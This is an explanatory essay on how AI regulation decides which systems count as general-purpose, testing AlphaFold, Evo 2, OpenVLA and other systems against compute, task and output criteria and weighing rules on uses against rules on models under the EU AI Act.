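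The different versions of AlphaFold explain part of the conflict. The 2021 program, AlphaFold 2, predicts how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. The broader AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The British paper could not have been about AlphaFold 3. Someone could consistently call AlphaFold 2 narrow and AlphaFold 3 general-purpose.

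The safety report's reasoning, though, suggests that the 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, should qualify as general-purpose too. The report counts models that predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Its examples are protein-structure models that researchers also use to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules attach and design small ring-shaped proteins. Researchers had already adapted AlphaFold 2 to tasks like these.

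Neither version would count as general under Wang and colleagues' training test. Both learned mainly from structures that scientists had already measured in the laboratory, so their developers trained them to produce a known kind of answer. Neither would meet the Commission's condition about language, images and video. Counting tasks is the only test that separates the two versions, and it does so only if the list treats each type of molecule as a separate task.

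The deeper disagreement is over whether a system that performs many tasks within one science counts as broad. The safety report defines general-purpose AI as performing a variety of tasks instead of specialising in "one specific function or domain". AlphaFold 3 performs several functions, but all in one domain, so it meets only half of this definition.

Calling AlphaFold 3 general-purpose tells us little about how it fails. Its failures are much closer to a chess engine's than to a chatbot's. It can predict a wrong structure, and a chemist might waste months on a drug as a result. But it doesn't read email, so nobody can redirect it with a hidden instruction, and it does no other kind of work that a fault could spread to, the way bad car advice spread to bank robbery.

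### The tests applied to five systems

The table applies the tests to a range of systems. The row for the assistant describes its underlying language model because the EU's definition covers models, not finished products. The robot-control model is OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model.

| System | Trained without a specific task? | Many distinct tasks? | Easy to adapt to new tasks? | More than 10²³ operations? | Generates language, images or video? |
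|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | Varies | No |
| Adaptive flight controller | No | No | No, only to new conditions | No | No |
| Language-model assistant | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evo 2 (largest version) | Yes | Yes, but all in biology | Yes, within biology | Yes | No |
| Robot-control model | Yes, before fine-tuning | Yes, but all involve moving objects | Yes, with some retraining | Close | No |

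The chess engine, the flight controller and the assistant each get the same classification under every test, so the dispute over the boundary doesn't affect most comparisons between narrow and general-purpose risks. The classification of the two newer kinds of model, which were trained broadly but act in one field, depends on the test.

Whether OpenVLA counts as general-purpose can depend on the criterion used. Its developers began with a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They added image-processing networks and trained the combined model on examples of robots at work, which brings the total closer to the threshold. The safety report lists OpenVLA as general-purpose, but the Commission's test suggests it is not, because it outputs only movements. A safety inspector would still have reason to care about its training, since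 robot models can inherit weaknesses from the general-purpose models they are built on. Knowing that OpenVLA outputs only movements would not help the inspector find those weaknesses.

None of the tests includes autonomy or access to tools or equipment. A chess engine stays in the same category whether it suggests moves or plays for money without supervision. MCAS, the system that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, would not have counted as general under any of them, either before or after Boeing raised the limit on its movements.

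### Regulating uses instead of models

Wang and colleagues think regulators should usually write rules for what people do with AI and what happens as a result, not for how the technology works. One language model can screen job applicants, where the main worry is discrimination; write bedtime stories, where it is unsuitable content; and draft contracts, where it is invented facts and leaked client information. A rule that covers the model in all these uses has to leave out such details and rely on features like size and training computation, which are easy to measure but reveal little about any particular harm.

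A computation threshold can also miss a bot that spreads false information, which may need little computation, and cover a harmless climate model, which may need a great deal. The Commission's condition about outputs excludes the climate model but doesn't help with the bot. As developers get the same abilities from less computation, a fixed threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

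Companies may redesign products to avoid a technical rule without making them safer. Wang and colleagues give an example from farming. EU law restricted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, in which scientists insert or rearrange particular pieces of DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, then bred plants with the traits they wanted. The law didn't cover these plants in the same way, although they may be just as risky. An AI developer could similarly avoid a rule by training a model to just under a threshold, or by splitting one model into several.

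The legal scholar Jonas Schuett makes a related argument in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019). He proposes that a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, be precise and understandable, be easy to apply, and survive technical change. He finds that existing definitions of "AI" fail the most important of these requirements. He recommends that lawmakers instead name the source of the risk, which could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting physically on the world. By the same standards, the Commission's threshold is precise and easy to apply but inflexible, and "significant generality" has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

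Facial recognition is narrow by almost any test. Some American states and cities have banned public authorities from using it, mainly because of concerns about surveillance and wrongful arrests. Lawmakers could write those bans without deciding how general the software was.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

The main reply is that a law about uses works only if lawmakers know what the uses will be. They can know this for a credit-scoring model, because its developer and customer both know its purpose from the start. But Wang and colleagues accept that many eventual uses of general-purpose models are hard or impossible to foresee. Uuk and colleagues add that even a model's developers may not know everything it can do, because some abilities appear only in response to the right kind of request.

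This matters for courts as well as lawmakers. Legal liability usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, so courts don't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone. The developer of a general-purpose model could make the same defence. The company that turned the model into a product could reply that it couldn't inspect or correct the weights. Anyone harmed may then find it expensive to establish who was responsible. Rules for the original model put at least some duties on the developer, who has the most control over it. Regulators would also have few such developers to supervise.

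Waiting for harmful uses to appear is a poor policy when the harm can't be undone. Wang and colleagues compare such cases with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and reactor designs directly because penalties after a meltdown would come too late. They accept technical thresholds as a last resort when rules about use are impractical, when the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the thresholds' benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Their examples of such harm include engineered pandemics and losing control of advanced AI.

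The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches, with rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, whether the software is narrow or general, and separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act covers most of the systems in the table reasonably well or leaves them to specialist regulators, such as those in aviation.

The Act's categories fit biological models less well. A powerful one may fall outside the rules for models because it isn't general enough, and designing proteins or DNA is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Schuett's suggestion of naming the dangerous capability would fill this gap without anyone having to decide whether AlphaFold 3 or Evo 2 is narrow. Regulators would then need a way to test for that capability before release, which is harder than estimating training compute from the number of parameters and tokens.
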